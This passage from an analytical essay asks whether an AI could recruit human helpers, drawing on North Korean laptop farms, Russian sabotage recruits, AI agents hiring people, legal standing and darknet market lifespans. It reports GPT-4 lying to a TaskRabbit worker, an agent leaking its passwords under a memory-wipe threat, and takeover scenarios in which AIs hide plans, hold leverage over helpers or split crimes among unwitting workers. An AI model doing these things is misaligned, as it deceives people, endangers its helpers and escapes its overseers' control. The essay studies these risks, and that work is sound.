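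Some of this recruitment happened in person. In 2023 Kejia Wang travelled twice to China to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean, and he later became its American manager. The scheme also has a government's backing, thousands of workers and years of practice. An AI starting alone would have to rely on job advertisements and hired brokers. The North Korean scheme uses both, but nobody has shown that they work as well without the rest of the operation.

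Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI official, said after Chapman's sentencing that even North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". The FBI has an interest in stressing the helpers' importance, but employers' own checks support his claim. Those checks also make the hosts a target for law enforcement. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that in September 2026 agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices. That is fewer than five devices per home, compared with Chapman's 90, which fits the FBI's observation that the workers now spread their laptops over more houses so that one raid does less damage. In October prosecutors announced charges against 14 people over a group that had collected about $3 million from some 70 companies. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, expected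 closing a laptop farm to have only a limited effect, according to *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026).

An AI applying for the same jobs would need less help with the work. North Korean workers have begun to pass whole jobs to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria for a fraction of the salary, and an AI could do most of those jobs itself. It could probably also produce a convincing face and voice for a video interview. But like the North Koreans, it would need Americans to receive the laptops and take the drug tests. A thousand instances of a model, each holding one job, would need more than 200 homes if each home held as many laptops as those in the Texas farms. Copying the model is quick, but somebody would have to recruit and pay each household and make sure it kept the arrangement secret.

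### Recruits for sabotage in Europe

People may host a laptop without thinking much about prison because it feels like a small favour. Strangers have also agreed to commit more obviously serious crimes for unseen clients, such as setting fire to a warehouse. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, and Russia turned to hired locals. The risk firm Dragonfly estimates that Russian officers carried out 64 percent of incidents in Europe before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024 (reported in Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*).

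The most detailed public count comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 people involved in them. About 95 percent of these people had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Money was the most important motive. Only 26 clearly supported the Kremlin, and most of those were also willing to take payment. Many of the others were in debt, out of work or refugees. Eleven were under 18.

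The pay was often low. About half of the perpetrators travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards, and most of these received only a few hundred euros. Committed supporters of Russia often got several thousand, probably because they would attempt more ambitious attacks. Advertised prices are in a similar range, though nobody knows how often anyone was paid. Lrytas' *Perspėja* (2026), citing an investigation by the news outlet Vot Tak, reports offers of $1,500 to $3,000 on the messaging service Telegram for arson against targets such as military equipment. Channels posing as British far-right groups offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle and £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque.

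Handlers often began with a simple task for a very small sum and raised both the pay and the danger over time. A recruit who has been paid twice has some reason to trust the client and some reason to fear him, since the recruit has probably broken the law. Jia Tan also started with small contributions and gained large powers, but this took two years of good work, while a handler needs only a little money and a few weeks.

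Many recruits also did not know whom they were serving. OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'*, an investigation by a network of journalists, quotes a German security source who called such agents "cheap, fast and safe" and said they often cannot tell whether they are working for a secret service or organised crime. In one case, after a hired man failed to burn down a house, the handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there. If recruits will accept whatever they are told about who is paying, an AI could pose as the client as well as a Russian officer does.

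Personal contacts also brought in recruits. ICCT found that friends were crucial in recruiting young people, and that Ukrainians from occupied territory commonly heard from someone they had known before the war. Other recruits came through prisons. Roughly 90 percent acted with at least one other person, often in larger groups, so one contact could bring in several people who had never spoken to the handler. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia. By Night, He Recruited Saboteurs* describes a Cuban-born dance teacher in Russia who recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. An AI could hire a recruiter like him, but it would have no long-standing friends or prison contacts of its own to recruit through.

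An earlier edition of the ICCT and GLOBSEC count, which *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus* summarises, had 110 incidents. Recruits carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21, a success rate of 81 percent. That rate covers only plots that investigators found and could link to Russia. It leaves out offers that everyone ignored, and nobody outside the Russian services can say how many messages it takes to find one arsonist. It also leaves out attacks that nobody solved. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified who was responsible.

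Some of the attacks that were carried out also failed. In September 2024 a network run by Russian military intelligence sent two pairs of men, one after the other, to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplied Ukraine. The second pair could not get the equipment to light. The network used a Colombian middleman in Spain and sent a Cuban to inspect the damage. An AI would need a similar chain of people, because it could not visit the site and would have to pay someone else to check whether the first person did the job.

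The campaign continues to grow. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) describes a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which found that arson attacks doubled from seven to 14 in the year to September 2026. According to the study, unskilled people recruited online were by far the largest group involved. Buying a dangerous act from a stranger has turned out to be fairly easy, but the institute concludes that the sabotage has failed in its main purpose, since European countries have not significantly cut their military aid to Ukraine and have raised their own defence spending.

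### What AI agents have hired people to do

AI agents have so far hired people mostly for errands. The first famous case happened during safety tests of GPT-4, before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, wanted to see whether the model could get past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. *The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals' full record of the case, shows that people did much more than in the popular version, in which an AI decided to hire a man and lied to him.

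The researchers told the model to hire a human to open an account with a captcha-solving service. They gave it a false name, a debit card with $250 on it and a login for TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model could not yet use a browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it. It wrote an advertisement offering $20, chose a worker and sent him an email address and password. A few minutes later, he reported that the account was ready.

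When the model tried to log in, it was shown another captcha and planned to have a copy of itself solve it. A researcher replaced that plan with the thought that the worker could solve captchas. The model asked him to, and he agreed. After the first puzzle he asked, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned privately that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse, then told him it had a vision impairment. He solved the next puzzle too. By the time the model had left him a five-star review and a tip, the captcha had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

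The model came up with the lie itself, and that is still worth remembering. But the researchers decided to hire someone, provided the money and the account, and came up with the most useful idea. The worker did less than an hour of paid work and would probably have done the same for anyone who asked politely.

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents as well as people post paid tasks and holds the payment in escrow. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. A single listing can have places for hundreds of people, so the 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total. They received 50,953 applications, and the median pay was $25 per person.

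Very few of the applicants got work. The listings had 295 filled places, and the arithmetic is

295 / 12,049 ≈ 2.4 percent of places filled

50,953 / 295 ≈ 173 applications for each filled place.

The paper is inconsistent about these numbers. One sentence describes the 295 as listings, which would mean that 97 percent of the 303 listings had found workers, but a table shows 168 still open. The paper's next sentence assigns 194 of the 295 to just nine listings, so the 295 must be filled places. Another table gives only 29,953 applications and a fill rate of 0.8 percent, which would mean about 96 filled places and more than 300 applications for each. On either set of figures, far more people wanted the work than got it.

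Some workers may have done jobs without being hired. Of 37 listings that posters had marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. As a test, one researcher applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid. Escrow does little to protect workers against this, because the client gets what he wanted before he owes anything.

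It is much harder to say how many of the employers were AIs. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 listings, or 32.7 percent, came through programmatic channels, which are meant for software. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds between them, which is too fast for a person typing. But a person can write a script that posts through these channels, and an AI agent can use the ordinary web page, so the true share of listings that an AI chose to post could be higher or lower than a third.

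Eight months later, 676 of the site's 779 listings, or 87 percent, were labelled "human", according to a count by the MIT researcher Iman YeckehZaare that Pérez Colomé (2026) reports in *Hire a human*, an article for El País. Another 72 were labelled as coming from an AI agent, and 31 were labelled "other". These figures don't show that the share of AI employers fell from 33 to 9 percent, because the user or the platform chooses the label and nothing in the public data confirms it. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including all 99 that had come through the programmatic channels. However, the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says that most listings come from humans who run or use agents, and he is in a better position to know than anyone reading the labels.

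In October 2026 a person earned $70 by standing in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." The client was a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the website. In Porto somebody accepted €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and film it, without learning why. People will do harmless things for small sums without asking who the client is or what the task is for, and they did this long before AI agents existed.

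One February listing, posted through the ordinary web page, offered $60 an hour to a native English speaker who would pretend to be someone else in job interviews and daily meetings, which is much the same service that North Korean workers buy. A related advertisement from the same client drew 72 applications. Applying is free, and some applicants might have backed out once they understood the job. Still, an AI could have looked for a facilitator among people already answering advertisements on a public website, without having to find a criminal forum. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 51 abusive listings and only one harmless one, so the site could have blocked many of these listings.

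Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, set up a shop called Andon Market for an AI to run. The AI hired two people to work there, which is a much larger commitment for them than walking in circles for €9. But Andon Labs formally employs them, so they can turn to a human company if their wages do not arrive. They agreed to take daily direction from an AI without having to trust it with their livelihoods. Most people will probably first work for an AI under this kind of arrangement, but we can learn little from it about whether they would work for an agent with no person or company behind it.

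AI agents have a limited record of hiring people compared with the human cases. No agent described here has run a laptop farm for years or talked a stranger into arson, though no one had given these agents the goal or the budget to try. The number of applicants on RentAHuman suggests that a shortage of willing people would not be the main obstacle. The human handlers' main advantages were money, brokers and old acquaintances, and an AI could get money and brokers.

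### Keeping the machines running

A person hiding in a rented room needs food, heat and an internet connection, and gets them from people who have no interest in what he is doing. An AI can get electricity and computing power in the same way, as long as someone pays the bill, but it depends on people much more than he does. His body repairs itself, and he can walk to another town if the landlord throws him out. An AI stops when its servers lose power. Those servers also wear out, and replacing them requires mines, chip factories and power stations, all of which need human workers.

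Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls AI that no longer has this dependence self-sufficient. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she defines it as AI joined to enough factories, mines and robots that it needs no physical or mental work from people to keep growing its own population. Her test is whether the AI would keep repairing its equipment, supplying power and making chips if a plague killed everyone. She considers self-sufficiency a requirement for any AI that set out to drive humanity extinct, since one that killed its maintenance workers too early would soon stop running.

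Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he allows a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about robots. Cotra believes that software limits today's humanoid robots more than hardware does, and that AI is improving the software quickly. Lee thinks the robots' hands are still poor and that the robots break down too often. He points to a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. The company has grown since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere.

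They also differ over knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone who worked in the world's chip factories disappeared, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart them, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. He argues that thousands of workers know things such as which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

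Cotra and Lee come closer to agreeing on a weaker milestone, which is more like the laptop farms and errands. Cotra describes an AI population kept running by a thousand unskilled people. They wear cameras on their heads, and the AI tells them what to do through earpieces. Lee agrees that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people altogether. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs are scattered around the world and a mine in Chile needs someone on site. He also doubts that people would put up with it, and hopes they would not.

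People who maintain power lines and data centres already keep AI systems running, however, and they do it for ordinary wages. They don't have to approve of the AI, just as the farmers who grew Satoshi Nakamoto's food didn't have to approve of Bitcoin. An AI would need their loyalty only if their employers or governments told them to stop. It would then have to persuade a large number of skilled people in many countries to defy those orders and keep working for it. Satoshi, Ulbricht and the North Korean programmers never needed anyone's loyalty just to stay alive.

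## Legal standing and the power to make a promise

A pseudonym covers only part of a person's life. Whoever used the name Satoshi Nakamoto presumably also had a legal name, a bank account and relatives who could inherit, and could have stepped forward at any time to claim the credit for Bitcoin. In 2021 Business of Business valued Satoshi's unspent coins at about $30 billion. Satoshi could have signed a contract to sell some of them and sued if the buyer didn't pay.

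An AI agent cannot fall back on legal standing, which is the ability to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It may hold the password to a cryptocurrency account, but if someone takes the coins, it cannot go to court to get them back.

Most of the human actors hardly used their legal standing while working under pseudonyms. A heroin seller on AlphaBay, for example, couldn't sue a customer any more than an AI could. Standing mattered when the actors wanted to spend their earnings or sign a lease. It would also matter to anyone who wanted more than a stranger's word before agreeing to help.

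### Why anyone would want to be sued

Law textbooks list the right to sue and the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A lender hands over money before being repaid. If nobody can sue the borrower, he may do better by keeping the money, and a lender who realises this won't lend. The borrower will regret being open to a lawsuit if a dispute arises, but he would not have received the loan without it.

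Schelling lists several situations in which a promise fails, such as when a contractor has no assets to pay damages or no audience whose good opinion he would lose by cheating. An AI agent usually has both problems. Even if a court heard a case against it, the winner could collect nothing, and its operator can open a new account when the old one gets a bad reputation.

### Hostages

Schelling's most extreme example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. Both would be better off if the prisoner could promise to keep quiet and be believed, but he has no way to make the promise believable. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked.

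*Codes of the Underworld* (Gambetta, 2009) examines how real criminals deal with this difficulty, since they can't take their disputes to court or rely on other official institutions. Some have built their own institutions. *Cosa Nostra Courts* (Thompson, 2022) uses declassified FBI reports to describe the American mafia's surprisingly formal courts, but those courts served an organisation whose members knew one another. Criminals without such an organisation can give hostages. According to a mafia witness, Colombian cocaine traffickers used to send family members to Europe as a guarantee, and their Calabrian partners sent people to Colombia.

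Compromising information can serve the same purpose as relatives, and it is easier to supply. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, tested the idea on 186 students in Bologna. Pairs of strangers decided at computers whether to start a joint venture. If either stayed out, each received €4.50. If both joined, a coin toss put one of them in charge of the proceeds. That player could share, which gave each of them €6.50, or take €8.50 and leave the other with a €1 loss. After eight rounds, the researchers labelled the 94 students who had chosen at least three times to take the €8.50 "hawks" and the rest "doves".

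In later rounds, some students could punish a partner they knew to be a hawk, which cost the hawk €4 and the punisher 50 cents. Hawks mostly cheated one another when punishment was impossible, but when it was possible, pairs of hawks who had both chosen to reveal their labels cooperated about as often as pairs of doves. Few hawks chose to reveal their labels, and those who did may have been unusually shrewd, so this comparison probably exaggerates the penalty's effect. But the penalty also increased cooperation among hawks who had no such choice because the computer revealed their labels automatically.

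Gambetta and Przepiorka add that this kind of hostage is useless between people whom no authority can punish. No court can convict an AI, but a company can shut down or retrain an agent that runs on its servers. If such an agent were secretly working against its operator's wishes and told a helper so, the helper could report it. The agent would have given a real hostage, as long as a shutdown would spoil its plans. If it had copies running elsewhere, the hostage would be worth much less.

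The exchange is more dangerous for the helper. Someone who hosts stolen-identity laptops for an AI leaves messages and payments that could send him to prison, and the AI can keep records of all of them. Gangs that make recruits commit a crime before joining have a similar one-sided hold over them. Gambetta and Przepiorka think people accept such a hold only when they expect a large reward. This kind of hold would help an AI keep a helper it already had, but it gives a new helper no reason to trust the AI.

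### Names on loan

When someone accepts a job that an agent posted on RentAHuman, the other party to the contract has to be a person or a company. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, lists the candidates as the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform. The website describes agents as the ones who "hire" and "manage" workers, which leaves open whom an unpaid worker could sue.

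Most agents get around their lack of legal standing by using someone else's. American banks must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account for a person, and they generally ask a business to name a human who controls it. An agent cannot truthfully supply any of this for itself, but it can spend from a human's existing account. RentAHuman accepts ordinary cards and bank transfers, so an agent with its operator's card can hire people there. When the Iranian lawyer tried to register as a worker, the platform replied that its jobs were not available in that country, so an AI with an American's card had better access to the site than the lawyer did.

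The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis tried lending an agent an identity in this way. They built it with OpenClaw, the free software that also ran MJ Rathbun, and it named itself Cassandra, or Cass. They gave it email, social media accounts and a payment card, and about two weeks to use them. According to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026), they asked Cass to report a pothole in London. Cass found the right address and sent a complaint, then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's real name. If the letter had contained a libel, the injured person would have pursued Fry.

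Other tasks went worse. Cass tried to buy 50 paperclips but couldn't get past shops' checks for bots, and ran up more than $100 in AI usage costs. A valid card let it open an online shop for novelty mugs, which it did without instructions, but it sold nothing, even after the team threatened to delete Cass if it had made no sale by 9 a.m.

Fry then joined the team's group chat from another phone number as "George", a software engineer. The team had told Cass to share nothing sensitive with George. He claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and could be restored only if it disclosed everything. Cass gave him its passwords and access keys and posted them on a public website. A human accomplice can be tricked too, but anyone thinking of helping an agent like Cass with something illegal should assume that it can't keep a secret, even if it sincerely promises to.

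### Substitutes for a promise

Paying in advance is the simplest solution, because the AI then has nothing left to promise. But the worker might take the money and do nothing, and the AI couldn't sue him. Schelling's remedy is to break a bargain into small pieces. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross, each will be tempted to let the other pay and then keep his own money. If they take turns making small gifts, neither risks more than one gift. Similarly, an AI that wanted $6,000 worth of work over 24 weeks could pay $250 at the start of each week and never lose more than $250 to a cheat. This suits a job like hosting laptops but not arson, which can't be done in small parts. The operator also keeps a great deal of control, because the money comes from the operator's card, which can be canceled between payments.

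Escrow can reassure a worker about pay, although the platform's agreement is still with whoever owns the account. Escrow covers only money, so it can't give a helper back three years spent in prison.

For larger dealings, a human trustee could hold property for an AI and sign contracts in his own name, so that a landlord or an employee would have someone to sue. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that acquired a fortune in cryptocurrency, depends on people in roughly this way. But a trustee who kept the money would owe the AI nothing that a court could enforce. If he also controlled the AI's accounts, he would effectively be its operator.

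The history of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, is a good reason to doubt the common assumption that a trustee with a known legal name is safer than one without. Its founder was known only as NomiChef and appeared online as a cartoon panda. In 2020 NomiChef copied the public code of a rival exchange and offered new tokens to traders who moved over, and within days the project had attracted more than a billion dollars. Then, over one weekend, NomiChef sold the tokens reserved for the founder, worth millions of dollars. The token's price crashed, and nobody knew whom to sue.

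NomiChef later returned the money without a court order and gave control of the project to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX. According to Business of Business, NomiChef had a deputy who could have taken over, but the deputy used a pseudonym too. Bankman-Fried was publicly known under his legal name and had a company and a growing reputation, but in 2023 a jury convicted him of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers, and he went to prison. He had not stolen from SushiSwap, so its users were not wrong to accept him as a caretaker.

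A legal name is a poor guide to whether someone will cheat, but it gives the victims legal recourse afterwards. Because Bankman-Fried's name was known, prosecutors could arrest him, and a bankruptcy court could collect what remained of FTX and pay its customers. NomiChef's investors had only a pseudonym, so they had to hope for a change of heart.

A company is the strongest substitute, because it can own property, sign contracts and be sued no matter who makes its decisions. JURIST's commentary describes a 1986 thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a company gradually replaces its workers with machines and its managers with computers, then buys back all its own shares. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice. A more recent proposal would place all of one person's agents in an "algorithmic corporation"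 that could make contracts and that courts could fine or bankrupt.

So far, the companies behind AI agents have human owners. When Andon Labs promises to pay the staff of its AI-run shop, the promise is made by the owners, who can replace the AI at any time. This is only a small handicap for an AI whose goals match its operator's. But an AI with secret plans would have to hide them from a trustee or director who can read the accounts and refuse to sign, and who may go to prison for signing.

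### When the job is a crime

A person deciding whether to help an AI with something dubious also has to consider who would take the blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines this question, mostly under UK law. Krook imagines agents that hire people through websites such as Fiverr, using card details or logins that a user must first supply. His five scenarios are an agent that turns to crime unprompted, a user who orders a crime, a user nobody can identify, a group of users, and a team of agents that instruct one another. In each, he considers whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired worker would be to blame, which makes 20 outcomes.

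Krook finds only one outcome in which someone is clearly guilty, the user who orders the crime. In ten others, guilt depends on what the person knew or intended, or on whether they were negligent. The remaining nine lead to no liability. Five of those nine are for the AI itself, which no court could convict in any scenario, so the gap in the law is smaller than it sounds. The more worrying cases are those in which an agent uses unwitting workers to commit a crime that its user did not want and its developer did not foresee, because there may be nobody to convict.

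An old principle would protect the workers in such a case. In *Saunders and Archer*, an English case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted him of murder and left her unpunished, because she was an "innocent agent". By the same reasoning, someone hired only to buy fertiliser or rent a storage unit has committed no crime if he knows nothing about the bomb. In a less dramatic example from JURIST's commentary, one worker notes when a certain person leaves a building each morning, a second photographs an address where the same person goes in the afternoon, and a third checks which car is parked outside a house at night. Of the people involved, only the AI agent's user would know that the three workers had helped a stalker.

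An AI that divides its work in this way can get illegal help from people who don't recognise the risk they are taking. People who understand the job, or who deliberately avoid asking about it, are in a much worse position. If the police can't identify the user, the worker may be the only human they can find, and Krook expects them to have a strong incentive to hold that worker responsible. The Americans who hosted laptops for North Korea took a similar risk for little pay, though a sensible person would want a lot of money for it.

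Krook proposes holding both users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, even if they intended no harm. That would give workers a reason to find out who is hiring them, though it could punish some who were fooled. He rejects punishing the AI, because a user could open a new account and start again.

### Promises of good treatment later

In Holden Karnofsky's scenario, AIs recruit some of their human allies by promising to treat them well after taking over. The allies would have to do their part first, and no independent court would exist to enforce the promise when the reward was due. *Credible Commitments*, a text on bargaining between states, observes that whoever makes a promise has to deliver on it when it works, whereas a threat has to be carried out only when it fails. An AI that had taken over would therefore owe every helper a reward at a time when it no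 longer needed their help.

Humans sometimes keep such promises out of honour or gratitude. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI need not have any such feeling and could keep its word only while that was useful. This is a prediction about future AIs, and developers do try to train their models to be honest. But even if they succeed with some models, a recruit would have trouble telling which ones, and an AI plotting a takeover would be unlikely to be one of them.

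Self-interest could make the promise more believable for a while. An AI that still needed people to repair its servers and run its power stations would have good reason to reward its first helpers, because the other people it relied on would see how it treated them. Timothy B. Lee forecasts that this dependence could last for decades. A cautious recruit would therefore ask for regular payments during those years and place little value on a reward promised for the end.

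Many recruits are less cautious. Q's followers waited years for mass arrests that they had no way to bring about. A promise that an economist would not believe can still attract people who like the future it describes. It would probably appeal less to people who mainly want cash, like most of Russia's hired saboteurs.

### Contract rights for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AIs the legal standing to make contracts, hold property, and sue people who damage them or their property. Their aim is to prevent a war between humans and AIs with different goals. At present, they write, anyone who makes a deal with an AI can break it without penalty. The AI's owner can also take whatever it earns, forbid the deal, or delete the AI.

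They begin with a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or leave the other alone. If both hold back, each side gets 3,000 points. A side that attacks while the other holds back gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would prefer peace. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it.

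Small trades are different because ordinary courts can enforce them. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Without a contract, a buyer who takes the goods and gives nothing in return gets 5 points, while an honest trade gives each side 3. If the seller can sue, cheating gets the buyer only 2, so the buyer keeps the bargain. The two sides can then keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each has 5,001 points, more than it could have gained by attacking. Peace is then better for both, as long as each expects the other to keep it. If either expects an attack, its best response is still to attack first.

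The model ignores discounting, which means valuing a later gain less than an earlier one. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would in general just require more trades, but it can also reverse the result. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only

3 / (1 − δ),

and this is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, both sides can discount the future by up to about 20 percent a year. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months would discount much more steeply, unless its new right to sue reliably protected it from deletion. The points are only illustrative, but the argument does need patient traders.

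Trade with an AI also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could be better than people at everything and still hire them. If computer chips were its scarcest resource, it would save them for its most valuable work and pay people to look after the servers, since people don't run on chips. They concede that the argument fails if the scarcest resource is energy, which people also need. In that case, the AI would do better to seize the power stations than to hire people.

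Some scholars doubt that the law much affects how people cooperate. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours in close-knit communities settle most disputes by informal rules. Salib and Goldstein answer that this works in small groups of people who deal with one another repeatedly, but that a large economy of strangers needs formal law. Strangers on the darknet markets traded with only ratings and escrow, which is evidence against Salib and Goldstein, but buyers making large purchases wanted more than a good rating. AIs could probably do a lot of minor business without contract rights, but a factory or a ten-year supply of electricity would be much harder to buy.

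The most serious objection is that rights would make AIs richer, and so more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein think that rights make little difference for weak AIs, which people can control anyway, or for overwhelmingly strong ones, which would attack regardless. For those in between, they argue that conflict is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights would only delay it. They admit that an AI could use its wealth to become overwhelmingly strong during the delay, and suggest that courts should stop recognising an AI's contracts if it uses its wealth to become more able to harm people. They would also refuse AIs any right to copy or improve themselves. Their case depends heavily on conflict being nearly certain without rights. If AIs without rights would mostly stay peaceful, giving them bank accounts would add a danger while preventing very little conflict. An AI with its own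 account could also hire people without going through an operator who might object.

American legislators have instead moved to deny AI legal personhood. Idaho passed a law doing so in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors. In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative in Kentucky, proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Laws like these rule out the contracts that Salib and Goldstein want, but people can still lend an agent a payment card, as Fry did, or form a company and let an agent run it.

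## Fear of capture, and how pseudonymous careers end

An AI cannot be sent to prison, whereas police could have arrested any of the human actors and did arrest several. The value of this immunity depends on how often arrest ends a pseudonymous career, and for most of the actors on record, something else ended it first.

### How long markets and sellers last

Darknet markets have left the best records, because customers had to be able to find them and anyone could see when one disappeared. The pseudonymous researcher Gwern Branwen kept a list of closures that several later studies used. He also kept a list of arrests to learn how risky the markets were, according to Motherboard's *This researcher is tallying arrests from dark web markets*.

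*Drugs and the darknet* (2017), a joint report by the European Union's drug-monitoring agency (EMCDDA) and police agency (Europol), covers 103 markets that had lasted 8.5 months on average. Seventy-eight had run for a year or less, including 14 that lasted less than a month, and the three oldest had run for just under four years. The true average was somewhat longer, because 14 markets were still open when the agencies counted.

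More recent markets have lasted longer. *Darknet markets*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), gives an average lifespan of one year and four months for 2010 to 2023. Even Abacus, the largest market for Western customers in recent years, ended in July 2025 in an exit scam, in which the operators close the site and keep the money they hold in escrow.

Individual sellers have short careers too. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, followed 9,386 sellers across 16 markets. Half were gone within 220 days, though about a quarter stayed active for years. Probably few of those who left early had earned enough to stop, because about 70 percent of all sellers never sold more than $1,000 worth of goods. Only 2 percent sold more than $100,000, and the top 1 percent made just over half of all sales.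 The pattern has lasted, as DarkOwl's *Darknet Market Vendor Analysis* counted 7,314 sellers active between January and April 2026, more than 2,000 of them with a single listing.

The record is worse for people who launch new cryptocurrencies. Uniswap, an exchange that runs as a public program, lets anyone list a token without giving a name. *Trade or Trick?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) identified more than 10,000 scam tokens there, roughly half of those listed. Most of the scam tokens' creators never meant to build anything, so the figure doesn't measure how often honest pseudonymous founders fail. But an honest founder, human or AI, has to persuade buyers who know that about half of the alternatives are fraudulent.

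### What immunity from arrest would be worth

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 5 percent of markets end each month and that police action accounts for 1.5 of those 5 percentage points. If the risk stays the same from month to month, the average market lasts

1 / 0.05 = 20 months.

If arrests stopped and nothing else changed, it would last

1 / 0.035 ≈ 29 months.

More generally, if police cause a share *s* of all closures, removing those closures multiplies the average life by 1 / (1 − *s*). Four counts provide empirical values for *s*. Two are described above. The third, *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), covers 31 large markets, 24 of which had closed. The fourth, *Dark Ending* by Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro, lists 21 major markets that closed between 2019 and 2022.

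| Count | Closed | Theft by operators | Voluntary | Police | Hacked, unclear or unknown | Longer average life without police closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMCDDA and Europol | 89 | 31 | 24 | 14 | 20 | 19% |
| Soska and Christin | 27 | 14 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 35% |
| *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* | 24 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues | 21 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 31% |

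On the broadest count, immunity from arrest would have lengthened the average career from 8.5 months to about 10. The gain is much greater among large markets, probably because police concentrate on them. In all four counts, theft by the operators ended more markets than the police did, though the counts overlap and so are not independent evidence. An operator who never stole the escrow money would have gained more time than one who could never be arrested.

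The arithmetic assumes that a market the police leave alone still faces the same risk of theft, hacking and retirement as before. That is doubtful. Cyjax's *Darknet quarterly review*, from a security company, argues that operators know their danger grows the longer they stay open, and that most of them take the money and leave before they can be caught. At least one voluntary closure had a similar cause, since Wang and colleagues report that the operators of the Versus Project retired over possible security problems. If half of the 55 thefts and retirements in the European count were really escapes from the police, then removing the threat of arrest would prevent those as well as the 14 raids. The average life would rise to

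8.5 × 89 / 47.5 ≈ 16 months.

The half is a guess, but it shows how easily the simple calculation could understate the value of immunity.

It could also overstate it. A market that survives usually grows, and its operators then hold more of their users' money. Evolution's administrators robbed their users when it was one of the two largest markets, and the administrators of some markets that police closed might have done the same a few months later. Wang and colleagues found that when a market closes, its buyers and sellers quickly move to another, which then grows and becomes more likely to close.

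Even the reasons given for a market's closure are uncertain. GI-TOC's *An archetypal drug market* recounts that when the market Archetyp went offline in June 2025, its users argued over whether the police or the administrators were responsible until a police notice appeared on the site. After Monopoly Market vanished in late 2021, README's *Criminals robbing criminals* reported that it might have been a carefully planned scam. German police had seized it, but this became public only in 2023.

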